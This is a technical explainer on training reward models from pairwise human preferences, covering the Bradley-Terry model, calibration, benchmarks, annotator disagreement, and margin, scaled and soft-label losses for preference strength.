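# Preference strength and context in pairwise data for training reward models

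## What does a reward model learn from ordinary pairwise comparisons?

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score meant to reflect human preference. AI developers use reward models to train chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A program can often check an answer in mathematics or code directly, but not in open-ended conversation, where training still depends on a learned score (Wang, He and colleagues, *Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026).

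Developers usually collect preferences as comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A comparison can bring out differences that separate ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators both rated and compared responses. They showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating.

### From a choice to a score

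The HelpSteer2 procedure is a fairly careful version of the usual one. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, chose the better response and recorded how much better it was. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses invalid. Three to five people judged each pair independently. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs where annotators disagreed too widely or the average was near zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Ordinary training ignores the recorded strength of preference and uses only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

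Other datasets are much larger and rely less on human annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs, most of them filtered or labelled automatically, guided by a smaller human-checked set.

A reward model normally starts as a language model. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. It ordinarily uses the hidden state to predict the next token. To get a score instead, developers add a linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the end of the response. Training sets the weights of this layer and usually adjusts the rest of the network too. The network scores each response separately, so after training it can score a response even when there is no other response to compare it with.

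Developers then use the score in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but in reinforcement learning the distances between them can also matter, because they affect how far each update moves the language model.

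### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive number w, its worth, and makes the chance of winning a comparison proportional to worth:

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A has a worth of 3 and B a worth of 1, A should win three comparisons in four. A neural network's output can be negative, so the usual step is to write w = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives

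P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its input is the reward gap, written Δ below, which is the model's score for one response minus its score for the other.

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

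L = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

Plain Bradley-Terry training counts every comparison equally. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ, the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so its size equals the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

| Reward gap | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Loss | Size of the gradient |
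|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair whose chosen response the model already scores 3 points above the rejected one therefore has about a tenth of the weight in the gradient of a pair it scores equally. If the model instead scores the chosen response 3 points below the rejected one, the pair has about twenty times the weight it would have with the scores reversed. This concentrates training on the model's mistakes, and also on the annotators' mistakes, since the loss is calculated the same way for a mislabelled pair as for a hard one. The gradient does not depend on how much better the chosen response was, so at the same score gap, a slightly smoother sentence and the removal of a dangerous instruction have equal weight.

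Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). The constant can differ between prompts, so the loss doesn't make a score of 4 on one prompt comparable to a score of 2 on another. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, trains several scoring heads and treats the spread of their scores as a sign of uncertainty. Heads that differ only by a constant would show a large spread even though they agree on every comparison, so the training includes a penalty that keeps scores near zero.

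Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling a gap of 1, for example, raises the higher-scored response's predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%. The gap has a fixed unit, the log-odds of winning, so it could be read as a measure of preference strength.

### What repeated labels would reveal

Suppose n people compare the same two responses and k of them choose A. The total loss is −k log σ(Δ) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(Δ)). Its derivative is zero when σ(Δ) = k/n, which means that the best-fitting gap is

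Δ = log(k / (n − k))

Given enough repeated choices, plain Bradley-Terry would recover a graded reward gap between two responses from win frequencies alone, without anyone reporting how strong their preference is. If A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with B, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1; if A wins 19 of 20, it is about 2.9.

Most datasets have far fewer than 20 labels per pair. With a single label, k equals n, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite gap is best. Even three to five labels may not help after the data is cleaned. In HelpSteer2, two votes for "slightly better" one way and one the other way average out to almost no preference, and Wang and colleagues excluded such pairs, about 22% of the samples, as too uncertain to train on. This is a sensible guard against noise, but it also removes the close calls from which a model would have learned what a small gap looks like.

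A reward model can learn about frequency only across pairs. Its weights are shared, so it cannot fit each pair's gap independently. If the network treats a hundred pairs alike and one kind of response wins 75 of them, the best common gap is again log 3. This much disagreement is realistic. Wang and colleagues, in their diffusion paper, cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. If every pair were equally contested and each annotator sided with the more popular response three times in four, two annotators would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²).

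How well this works depends on which pairs the network treats as alike. A large network can also widen the gaps between its scores by memorizing individual labels, which is one reason, as Lambert notes, the common practice is to train on the data only once.

How reliably a response wins comparisons can differ from preference strength, which is how much better people judge it to be. Correcting the spelling of a name might win nearly every comparison, although nobody cares much about it. A bold joke might delight six readers in ten and annoy the other four. Plain Bradley-Terry training would give the spelling correction the larger reward gap because it wins more often.

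### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. It ignores the size of the gap. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scores a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and a version with one crucial wrong word at 4.47, which counts as a full success. It scores a longer version of the wrong answer at 4.66, which counts as a full failure.

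A model is well calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among all the comparisons where it gives a response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins about 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons.

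Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons, where the "favoured" response is the one with the higher score:

| Predicted chance for the favoured response | Comparisons | Average prediction | Actual wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 40 | 60% | 22 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 40 | 80% | 28 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 17 (85%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08. The accuracy is 67%, since the favoured response won 67 times. Multiplying every score by 3 keeps the responses in the same order, so accuracy is still 67%, but the predictions rise to about 77%, 98% and almost 100%, and the ECE rises to roughly 0.23. Conversely, a model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% each time and has an ECE of zero, but it is no use for choosing between responses.

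Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so if the calculation keeps that order, the first response wins 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each direction. Sorting by the favoured response, as in the table, has the same effect.

### The benchmarks

Much of the published evidence on training methods consists of accuracy on public test sets. *RewardBench* (2024), the oldest of the widely used ones, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, covering chat, safety and reasoning. By 2026 it is of little use for judging strong models. The best *Skywork-Reward-V2* model reaches 97.8%, and Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably bring gains elsewhere. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation,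 among top models, between RewardBench scores and the quality of the language models trained with them. RewardBench remains useful mainly for comparing methods tested in the same experiment and for interpreting older results.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of the general benchmarks. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, and for most of them a reward model must rank one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A subset called Ties is unusual in testing the gaps between scores as well as their order. Correct answers should be further above the wrong ones than they are from each other. Reward models can still improve on the benchmark. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a best score of 86.0%, from a system that had extra evidence for each example, and the strongest Skywork model has 86.5%. Across 113 reward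 models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-N results. Scores were much less closely related to the results of PPO training, where low scores identified poor reward models but the decent and the good ones produced similar language models.

In RM-Bench, most pairs come from a single language model, and the rejected response contains a subtle error. Liu and colleagues wrote each response in three styles, from terse to long and formatted. "Hard" accuracy covers the cases where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The best average accuracy is now 96.0%, which leaves little room for improvement, but hard accuracy still varies widely between models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 42.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, against 93.5% for the best Skywork model.

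These benchmarks are a weak guide to calibration with human opinion. *RewardUQ* finds an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench for the models it examines in detail, but the dataset has only one verdict per pair, so the figure measures calibration against that verdict, not against how people would divide. The benchmarks also leave out differences between users, which *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticizes.

Ordinary training data has the same two omissions, preference strength and context. An annotator who marks a response "much better" and one who marks it "slightly better" produce identical training examples, unless a modified loss uses the grade. Context is information besides the prompt and responses that the preference depends on, such as a criterion, a scenario or a user profile. If an annotator picks the shorter of two medical answers because the reader is in a hurry, the dataset records that the shorter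 answer won but not that the reader was in a hurry.

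## How is preference strength recorded, and how reliable are the labels?

Most datasets that record preference strength get it by asking annotators directly. The annotator picks the better response and then chooses a preference grade, a label such as "slightly better" or "much better".

### The scales in use

For Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, annotators had to choose one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better or "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade does not distinguish annotators who are certain that the two responses are nearly equal from those who have no idea which is better.

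HelpSteer2-Preference scores each pair in whole numbers from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues left out the tie to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder for differences. Some annotators still wrote in their comments that the responses were equal. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used the same scale for 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 annotators.

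MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has a coarser scale, on which annotators mark a tie, a slight preference or a clear preference. Each pair has four labels from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection.

These scales don't correspond exactly. An annotator who sees no difference between two responses would choose a tie in MultiPref, "negligibly better / unsure" in the Llama 2 data and "slightly better" in HelpSteer2.

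The HelpSteer2 guidelines define each grade in writing:

- "Slightly better" is for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference. The responses should be equally correct and follow the instructions equally well.
- "Better" is for a clear difference, typically where the worse response is still appropriate.
- "Much better" is for a significant difference, such as a correct answer against an incorrect one. In the example given to annotators, a prompt asks for a list with lower-case markers, and the worse response has capitals and also gets facts about respiration wrong.

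Annotators are supposed to prefer the shorter response when two seem otherwise tied, so some "slightly better" labels reflect this rule rather than a real preference. The definitions of the three grades also leave a lot to judgment. A difference in formatting can justify any grade, depending on whether the annotator considers it minor, clear or major.

### From several labels to one

Each HelpSteer2 pair received three to five labels. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest labels and rounded the result to a whole number to give each pair one grade. They dropped pairs whose three closest labels spanned more than two points, which removed about 10% of the pairs and left 9,125. They then removed pairs whose average rounded to zero, leaving 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

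To measure agreement, they used quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' labels) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the differences are squared, two annotators who choose opposite sides lower kappa far more when both answer "much better" than when both answer "slightly better". The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the closest three labels and applying the spread rule raised it to 0.843, and removing the zero averages raised it to 0.878.

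Wang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that removing outliers works, but some of it would appear even with random labels. If three annotators each picked one of the six grades at random, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would span two points or less, and in 54 of those all three labels would favour the same response. The pairs that survived the filter would therefore have a kappa of about 0.8.

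The spread rule would have removed 72% of pairs if each had three random labels. It removed only 10% of HelpSteer2's pairs, so the real labels are much better than random. But the 10% understates the disagreement, because the rule can never remove a pair that has five labels. At least three of the five must favour the same response, and those three grades can differ by at most two points.

The raw 0.489 is therefore a better guide to how well annotators agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports even lower unfiltered figures of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is based on preferences inferred from separate ratings of the two responses. HelpSteer3 has a kappa of 0.890, but only after the same kind of filtering.

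Filtering also changes which questions the reward model is trained on, because it disproportionately removes the hard pairs, where people weigh real advantages differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object to filtering for this reason in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A high kappa on the remaining pairs does not show how a model should score the contested ones, and users will keep asking questions of that kind.

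### Ratings and position

HelpSteer2's preference grades can be partly checked, because annotators rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale before comparing the two. The difference between the two ratings correlates with the preference score at 0.90. The ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences and by three or four points in 93.4% of strong preferences.

This is good evidence that the grades track something annotators care about, but weaker evidence that the grades are reliable, since the same people gave the ratings and the grades one after the other and would naturally try to be consistent. The ratings and grades also don't always match. Some equally rated pairs still drew a consistent preference, and 7.4% of the pairs show no overall preference even though their ratings differ by at least one point.

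The order of the responses may have slightly affected the labels. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap comes from "slightly better" labels, which favored the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. This would be expected if order influences annotators mainly when they see little difference between the responses. Wang and colleagues suggest recency as one explanation, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. The separate ratings also favor the second response, which scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and lower in 33.9%.

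### Why one person's "much better" is another's "better"

People use scales differently even when they agree about the items. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ways of collecting aesthetic judgments. Its annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, for 10% of ratings, and another used them for 81%. If annotators' use of preference grades varies similarly, some will choose "much better" often and others rarely.

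The distribution of strength labels also differs between parts of HelpSteer3 labelled by different vendors. In the general, science and code parts, which Scale AI's annotators labelled, the most common grades are near "better" in either direction. In the multilingual part, which came from Translated, the labels cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so the responses differed less.

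Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI also supplied the labels for HelpSteer2, and those cluster around zero. The code and multilingual prompts both came from the ShareGPT collection, yet the code grades are strong. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to assume that a 2 means the same preference strength in different datasets.

Annotators can also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Two such people could grade the same pair differently even if both use "much better" carefully.

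Two methods can reduce the problem of annotators using the strength scale differently. Kaufmann and colleagues, who call self-reported strength "inherently noisy", compare grades only within the work of one annotator, so frequent use of strong grades by one person doesn't distort comparisons with others. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose dropping the scale and asking which of two preferences is stronger. Annotators then don't need to agree on what "much better" means, but each question involves four responses instead of two.

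### Weak preference and disagreement

An average near zero can mean that everyone has a weak preference, or that people have strong preferences in opposite directions. The table applies the HelpSteer2 procedure to five sets of labels. The first three are invented, and the last two are examples from Wang and colleagues.

| Individual labels | Plain average | Result under the HelpSteer2 procedure |
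|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 ("slightly better") |
| 3, 3, 3, −2, −2 | 1.0 | 3 ("much better") |
| 1, 1, 1, −3, −3 | −0.6 | 1 ("slightly better") |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | Removed for wide spread |
| −1, −1, 1 | −0.33 | Removed because it rounds to zero |

A plain average can give the same grade to five people with a mild preference and to a group with strong preferences on both sides. Keeping only the three closest labels separates those two cases but merges others. If three people mildly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the first response is graded "slightly better", the same as if all five mildly preferred it, even though the plain average favours the second.

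The difference affects what a chat assistant should do. The choice of answer matters little if everyone finds one slightly better. It matters a lot when the best answer depends on the user, with half strongly wanting one answer and half strongly wanting the other.

Strong disagreement between annotators is common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators chose different winners, with at least one label stronger than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

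They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair. The most common was the length or detail of the responses, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, the two responses to a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. About a fifth of the cases in each dataset involved prompts with more than one valid reading. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the categories (a kappa of about 0.6), but carelessness is clearly not the main source of disagreement.

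Adding more annotators of the same kind may not reveal disagreement between different kinds of annotators. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, so a project that hired only one group would have recorded all of these pairs as unanimous. But the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of them and named opposite winners on 9.2%. These were the easier pairs, so the rate of opposite winners is probably higher in the dataset as a whole.

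A single published grade doesn't show how each annotator labeled a pair. Zhang and colleagues could study HelpSteer2 only because its creators helped them release the individual labels, including those for pairs that the original dataset left out.

### Do strong grades hold up better than weak ones?

If grades measure preference strength, a second annotator should agree on the winner more often when the first chose "much better" than when the first chose "slightly better". Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They hid one annotator's label at a time and kept the cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. The hidden label named the same winner 96.35% of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, and every time when it was higher.

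Khorasani and colleagues caution that the result does not show that the grades are equally spaced or that they work as probabilities. A more basic problem is that HelpSteer3's filtering would produce the perfect score however unreliable the original grades were. The dataset excludes pairs whose three closest labels span more than two points, so a dissenting −1 can remain only beside two labels of 1. Once the other two labels average more than 1.5, the filter has already removed any pair with a dissenting label.

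Asking the same person twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) they had first labeled "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had labeled "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use, so they trained and tested their model only on the strong ones.

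The 15-point difference is in the direction one would hope for, but the sample is tiny. A rough 95% interval runs from −7 to 37 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the answers coming from only ten people. The 73.9% may be more striking, since it means that about a quarter of the strong preferences did not last three days. These participants were judging how an assistant should use their personal information, and people's views on that are probably less settled than their views on whether an answer is correct.

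Inconsistent annotators can also shift the results in one direction instead of just adding noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. However, repeat tests can't detect annotators who consistently misunderstand the question, such as someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

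## How can preference strength enter the loss?

To use preference grades in training, developers have to turn each grade into a number and put that number somewhere in the loss. Plain Bradley-Terry training minimizes −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. For the Llama 2 reward models, Meta subtracted the number from Δ, which gives the margin loss. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used the number as a weight that multiplies the whole loss, and this is called the scaled loss. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes a soft-label loss, which uses the number as the target probability that the chosen response wins instead of treating that win as certain.

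| Loss | Formula | Pull on the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 1 − σ(Δ) |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 1 − σ(Δ − m) |
| Scaled | −w log σ(Δ) | w(1 − σ(Δ)) |
| Soft-label | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | p − σ(Δ) |

The pull is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to Δ. Training widens the gap when the pull is positive and narrows it when negative. Stronger grades get a larger m, w or p. Setting m to 0, w to 1 or p to 1 gives the plain loss.

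### What each change does to the gradient

The margin loss shifts the loss curve by m. With a margin of 3, a pair that the model already scores 3 points apart in the right order has a pull of 0.5, which plain training gives only to a pair with equal scores. The pull drops to 0.05 only when the gap reaches 6. The loss keeps falling slowly however wide the gap gets, so the margin isn't a hard threshold.

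A margin cannot raise the pull above 1. When the model scores a pair 3 points apart in the wrong order, the pull is already 0.95 in plain training, and a margin of 3 raises it only to 0.998. The margin therefore mostly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly or nearly correctly.

The scaled loss multiplies each pair's gradient by a fixed weight, whatever the reward gap. Wang and colleagues compare this to sampling strongly graded pairs more often, so a pair with weight 3 counts as three copies of a pair with weight 1. The gradient is already small for pairs the model ranks correctly by a wide gap, so the extra weight mostly affects strongly graded pairs that the model gets wrong. Only the ratios between weights affect which scores fit best, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 have the same best solution as 10, 20 and 30. The absolute size of a margin does matter, because margins are in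 the same units as the reward gap, the log-odds of winning.

The pull of the soft-label loss is zero when the predicted probability σ(Δ) equals p, and beyond that point training narrows the gap. Rearranging the formula shows why:

soft-label loss = −log σ(Δ) + (1 − p)Δ

This loss equals the plain loss plus a penalty of 1 − p for each point of reward gap. When p = 0.75, each extra point adds a penalty of 0.25, which soon exceeds the reduction in the plain loss from widening the gap.

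A grade of "slightly better" is evidence both that the chosen response is better and that it isn't much better. The margin and scaled losses use only the evidence that it is better. If the model scores the chosen response in such a pair 10 points higher, these two losses still widen the gap very slightly, and only the soft-label loss narrows it.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues calculated the losses below for grades 1 ("slightly better") and 3 ("much better"), using the grade itself as the margin and as the weight. The number in brackets is the pull.

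| Reward gap | Grade | Plain Bradley-Terry | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 (0.05) | 0.127 (0.12) | 0.049 (0.05) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 (0.05) | 0.693 (0.50) | 0.146 (0.14) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 (0.27) | 0.693 (0.50) | 0.313 (0.27) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 (0.27) | 2.127 (0.88) | 0.940 (0.81) |
| −1 | 1 | 1.313 (0.73) | 2.127 (0.88) | 1.313 (0.73) |
| −1 | 3 | 1.313 (0.73) | 4.018 (0.98) | 3.940 (2.19) |
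| −3 | 1 | 3.049 (0.95) | 4.018 (0.98) | 3.049 (0.95) |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 (0.95) | 6.002 (1.00) | 9.146 (2.86) |

When annotators rate one response "much better" and the model scores it 3 points higher, the margin loss is 0.693, the same as the plain loss when the two scores are equal. The scaled loss is 0.146, three times the plain loss of 0.049.

Wang and colleagues worry more about the case with a gap of 1 and a grade of 3. The model ranks the pair correctly, yet the margin loss is 2.127, and they suggest that a loss this high could move the model away from correct predictions. It can't do that on the pair itself, because the loss pushes the gap wider whatever its current size. Any harm would have to come through the network's shared weights, if widening one correct gap disturbs the scores of other responses.

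They also note that the scaled loss penalizes drastic mistakes about 50% more than the margin loss does (9.146 against 6.002). This understates the difference, because training follows the gradient, not the size of the loss. For the same pair, the gradient is nearly three times as large under the scaled loss, with a magnitude of 2.86 against 1.00.

The extra weight on strong preferences helps only if the label is right. Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be more robust to annotation errors, because annotators make more errors on slight preferences, which get the least weight. This is reasonable if strong grades are more reliable. But at the same reward gap, one mistaken "much better" label does as much damage as three mistaken "slightly better" labels.

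Suppose the soft-label loss uses targets of 0.75 for grade 1 (a slight preference) and 0.95 for grade 3 (a strong one). At a gap of 3, the pull is −0.20 for the slight preference and almost zero for the strong one. At a gap of −3, the pulls are 0.70 and 0.90, so the grade matters proportionally less when the model's ranking is badly wrong.

### What the losses converge to

The losses would also produce different score gaps with unlimited data. Suppose many people compare responses A and B, a share q of them choose A, and Δ is now A's score minus B's. Plain Bradley-Terry training makes the predicted probability of choosing A equal to q, so when q is 75%, Δ is log 3, or about 1.10.

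With the margin loss, suppose every label carries the same margin m, in favour of whichever response it chose. The average loss is

−q log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ − m)

and it is lowest when the two groups of labels pull equally hard in opposite directions:

q(1 − σ(Δ − m)) = (1 − q)(1 − σ(−Δ − m))

This is a quadratic equation in exp(Δ), and its positive solution is

exp(Δ) = [(2q − 1)eᵐ + √((2q − 1)²e²ᵐ + 4q(1 − q))] / (2(1 − q))

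For q = 0.75 and m = 1, the gap is about 1.78, which implies that A wins 86% of the time. For m = 3, the gap is about 3.70, which implies 98%. The margin exaggerates any majority preference, though an even split still gives a gap of zero.

The overshoot happens because the pull has a ceiling. At the plain solution of 1.10, each side's total pull is 0.19. Adding a margin of 1 nearly doubles the pull of the votes for A, to 0.36. The votes for B go against the model's ranking, so they are already closer to the ceiling and their pull rises only to 0.22. The gap then grows until the two sides balance again.

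The overshoot can also be understood from what the margin loss assumes about each label. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the same loss in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They suppose that random noise is added to each score before the comparison. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, A comes out ahead with probability σ(Δ), as in Bradley-Terry, and comes out ahead by more than m with probability σ(Δ − m). The margin loss therefore treats each label as a report that the winner's lead after noise is added was greater than m.

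The third possibility is that neither response leads by more than m. If two responses have equal scores and m is 1, each wins 27% of the time, and 46% of comparisons have no winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats these cases as ties, using a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, who reasoned that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold. In their model, the probability of a win is σ(Δ − m), where m is the threshold. The loss has a separate term for ties, which pushes the gap towards zero.

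Without recorded ties, the margin loss can overestimate the reward gap. Suppose the true gap is 1.10 and the threshold is 1. A then wins 52% of comparisons, B wins 11%, and 37% are ties. If developers discard the ties, A wins 83% of the remaining comparisons, and the margin loss fits a gap of about 2.4, more than twice the true one. HelpSteer2 has the same weakness because it contains no ties.

The scaled loss has a simpler solution. If votes for A have weight w(A) and votes for B have weight w(B), it settles where

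σ(Δ) = q·w(A) / (q·w(A) + (1 − q)·w(B))

Equal weights cancel, so a pair with 75% support for A stays at 75% whether everyone said "slightly better" or "much better". If votes for A weigh 3 and votes for B weigh 1, support for A becomes 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Unequal weights add log(w(A)/w(B)) to the reward gap in the unweighted solution.

The soft-label loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the average target. Even for a single label, the best reward gap is finite. It is log(p / (1 − p)) for a target of p, or about 2.94 for a target of 0.95. Under the margin, scaled and plain losses, a single label has no finite best gap, so the final gap depends partly on when training stops.

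A soft label can also combine several raters' choices, so that p is the share who chose A, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Minimizing the loss then brings the predicted probability as close as possible to that share in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This p is measured, whereas a p that comes from a grade is the developer's guess at how reliably a preference of that strength would hold.

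Using that guess for every individual vote counts uncertainty twice. If 75% of people choose A and every label has a target of 0.95, the average target for A is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.725. With a target of 0.75, the average is 0.625. The split in votes already reflects how much people disagree, and the targets move the average further toward 0.5. Targets based on grades are better suited to pairs with one merged label.

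For each loss, the table shows the chance of A winning that training converges to, using the same margins, weights and targets as the worked example.

| Labels on one pair | Plain Bradley-Terry | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for A, 25% for B, all grade 1 | 75% | 86% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 75% for A, 25% for B, all grade 3 | 75% | 98% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 75% for A at grade 3, 25% for B at grade 1 | 75% | 98% | 90% | 77.5% |
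| 75% for A at grade 1, 25% for B at grade 3 | 75% | 85% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 60% for A at grade 1, 40% for B at grade 3 | 60% | 60% | 33% | 47% |

Under the margin loss, the strength of the minority's preference has little effect. When the votes for B change from "slightly better" to "much better", A's chance drops only from 86% to 85%, because the gradient from those votes is already close to its maximum. Under the scaled loss, A's chance drops from 75% to 50%, because that loss treats a grade as a number of votes, and one "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" votes.

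The last row has the same proportions as the earlier example of three mild preferences against two strong ones. The HelpSteer2 procedure turns that example into a slight preference for A, but a reward model trained on the individual labels with the scaled loss would rank B above A.

HelpSteer2's merged grades prevent such conflicts within a pair, but conflicts can still arise between pairs that the network treats alike. If well-formatted answers win 60 comparisons slightly and lose 40 badly because of factual errors, the scaled loss would train a network that detects only formatting to give well-formatted answers lower scores than other answers. The plain and margin losses would both train it to score them about 0.4 points higher.

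### One name for several things

Papers use the word "margin" inconsistently. The appendix of *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a formula titled "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that multiplies the loss by a weight for each grade, which makes it a scaled loss by the definitions used here. The weights of 1, 3 and 10 follow those of an earlier reward model, INF-ORM.

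The notation and terminology are also confusing. Wang and colleagues use the letter m in both losses and also call the annotators' grade a margin. Chen and colleagues use "reward margin" for the reward gap itself, as is common in work on DPO. Amini and colleagues call the subtracted number an "offset".

The safest way to tell a margin loss from a scaled loss is to check where the preference strength value appears in the formula. A margin loss has it inside the logistic function, and a scaled loss has it outside the logarithm. Confusing the two could easily lead a reader to attribute a result to the wrong method, because a large value on a pair the model already ranks correctly has a strong effect in the margin loss but a weak one in the scaled loss.

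### Where the numbers come from

Developers set the margin for each grade by hand. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". It also tried margins a third as large. If 75% of people choose A in a pair and every label is "significantly better", the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 86% with the smaller margins and 98% with the larger ones.

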